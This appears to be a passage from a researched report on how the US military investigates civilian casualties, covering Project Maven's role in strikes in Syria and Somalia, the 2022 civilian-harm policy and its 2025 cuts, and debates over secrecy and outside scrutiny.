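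A related RAND commentary, *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), reports that each command kept its casualty data in separate spreadsheets. It also describes a damage assessment stored on a classified network that the officials reviewing the case couldn't use. In another case, the military had replaced the program that stored its drone video, and an official had to fly to another country to watch it. The analyst's note about Minab was inaccessible for a similar reason.

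The military often learned little from finished investigations. The investigations varied widely in detail, and commanders usually treated each case separately. Even the people involved in a strike often never saw the results. McNerney and colleagues recommended a standard report for every incident, shorter than an investigation but detailed enough to compare cases. Such reports could show, for example, whether several commands had made the same mistake with old database entries.

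### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Investigators have even less evidence when nobody discloses that AI played a part. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who told NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home.

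The military rejected the survivor's claim. It opened another review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The public evidence doesn't show whether the software labeled the vehicle hostile or only flagged its presence, so outsiders can't tell how much the software contributed to the error.

Shabibi also compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's introduction there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, which come from Airwars' records of alleged US strikes:

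| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If the number of civilian deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and roughly 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

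The comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities," which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi therefore concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. To test the effect properly, researchers would need records showing whether the software contributed to each strike and what it detected.

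### US civilian-harm policy since 2022

The Kabul strike and Khan's reporting led the Pentagon to adopt a new policy. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* of August 2022 created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and assessment cells at commands. It also called for teams to study the civilian environment and for red teams to challenge a plan's assumptions in order to prevent mistaken identification. The department issued Instruction 3000.17 in December 2023. By October 2024, nearly all of the 166 planned positions had been filled, according to CIVIC (2024).

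The plan was meant to improve evidence before and after strikes. A shared data platform would have replaced the separate spreadsheets, and three of its five test versions were complete. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the platform had been on track to start in October 2025.

That changed after February 2025, when officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the program. The Army stopped paying for the platform and for red-team instructors, and the plan's steering committee stopped meeting. The inspector general found that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of September 2025, partly because of hiring delays and weak oversight that predated the cuts. The inspector general also warned that the department might not comply with its own instruction, which federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief didn't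 agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

Senior commanders had opposed closing the program. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that Hegseth offered them three options in early 2025. Nine commands chose a 65% staff cut that kept the program running, and two asked to keep all of it. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. It wanted to keep its 16 staff and considered nine the minimum, but had one when the Iran war began. (Earlier reports put the original team at ten.)

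The center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials told Turse that the remaining staff weren't allowed to investigate major incidents, including Minab. The center has also been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. It could help search long files, but it can't interview witnesses or recover video that nobody saved. Without the shared platform, it may also have trouble finding the records.

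The policy may partly return. In April 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief proposed a program with 70 full-time staff, and commanders supported it. As of August, Hegseth hadn't announced a decision. The proposal emphasized work done after a strike (investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims), but it would also let regional commands rebuild their teams.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

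Under Instruction 3000.17, commands must publish the status and results of their casualty reviews at least quarterly. They can withhold information if publishing it might expose classified sources, break a promise of confidentiality, interfere with a continuing investigation or spread an enemy's disinformation. The Department of Defense also warns that an adversary could combine individually harmless details to find a pattern. For example, a list of every strike that relied on old imagery might show where US surveillance is weak.

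There is also an argument for confidentiality inside the military, since some troops may speak more openly if their names and statements stay private. Officers told Mahanty that the word "investigation" can frighten troops, who associate it with punishment and resent having quick decisions second-guessed. Instruction 3000.17 partly addresses this concern by telling commands to leave out findings about individual responsibility when they share lessons.

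Critics reply that a military can't credibly judge itself from records that nobody else may see. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls for the Minab findings to be made public and for discipline or prosecution where appropriate. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the cuts have left victims without access to repair and amends. A family that doesn't know why the military rejected its claim can't point out that staff searched the wrong street or the wrong day.

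Outsiders often find facts that the military's records lack, and on this important point the evidence favors the critics. The Kabul footage is the clearest example. But outsiders need somewhere to send what they find. Zhang (2026) writes in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Southern Command, which oversees operations in Latin America, told Airwars it lacked the infrastructure to handle reports of civilian harm.

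Official acknowledgment is still possible. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an August 2026 Pentagon report to Congress, which accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars had already documented the campaign strike by strike. The Pentagon report leaked to the media before it was available online. Its total of 153 civilians killed in 2025 excluded people killed in US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

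Readers can learn little about the evidence behind a strike from a death count. Without naming sources, military commands could also publish details such as the type and age of the main evidence and whether anyone had checked a building's current use. If even that would reveal too much, an outside reviewer with security clearance could read the full file and publish only a conclusion.
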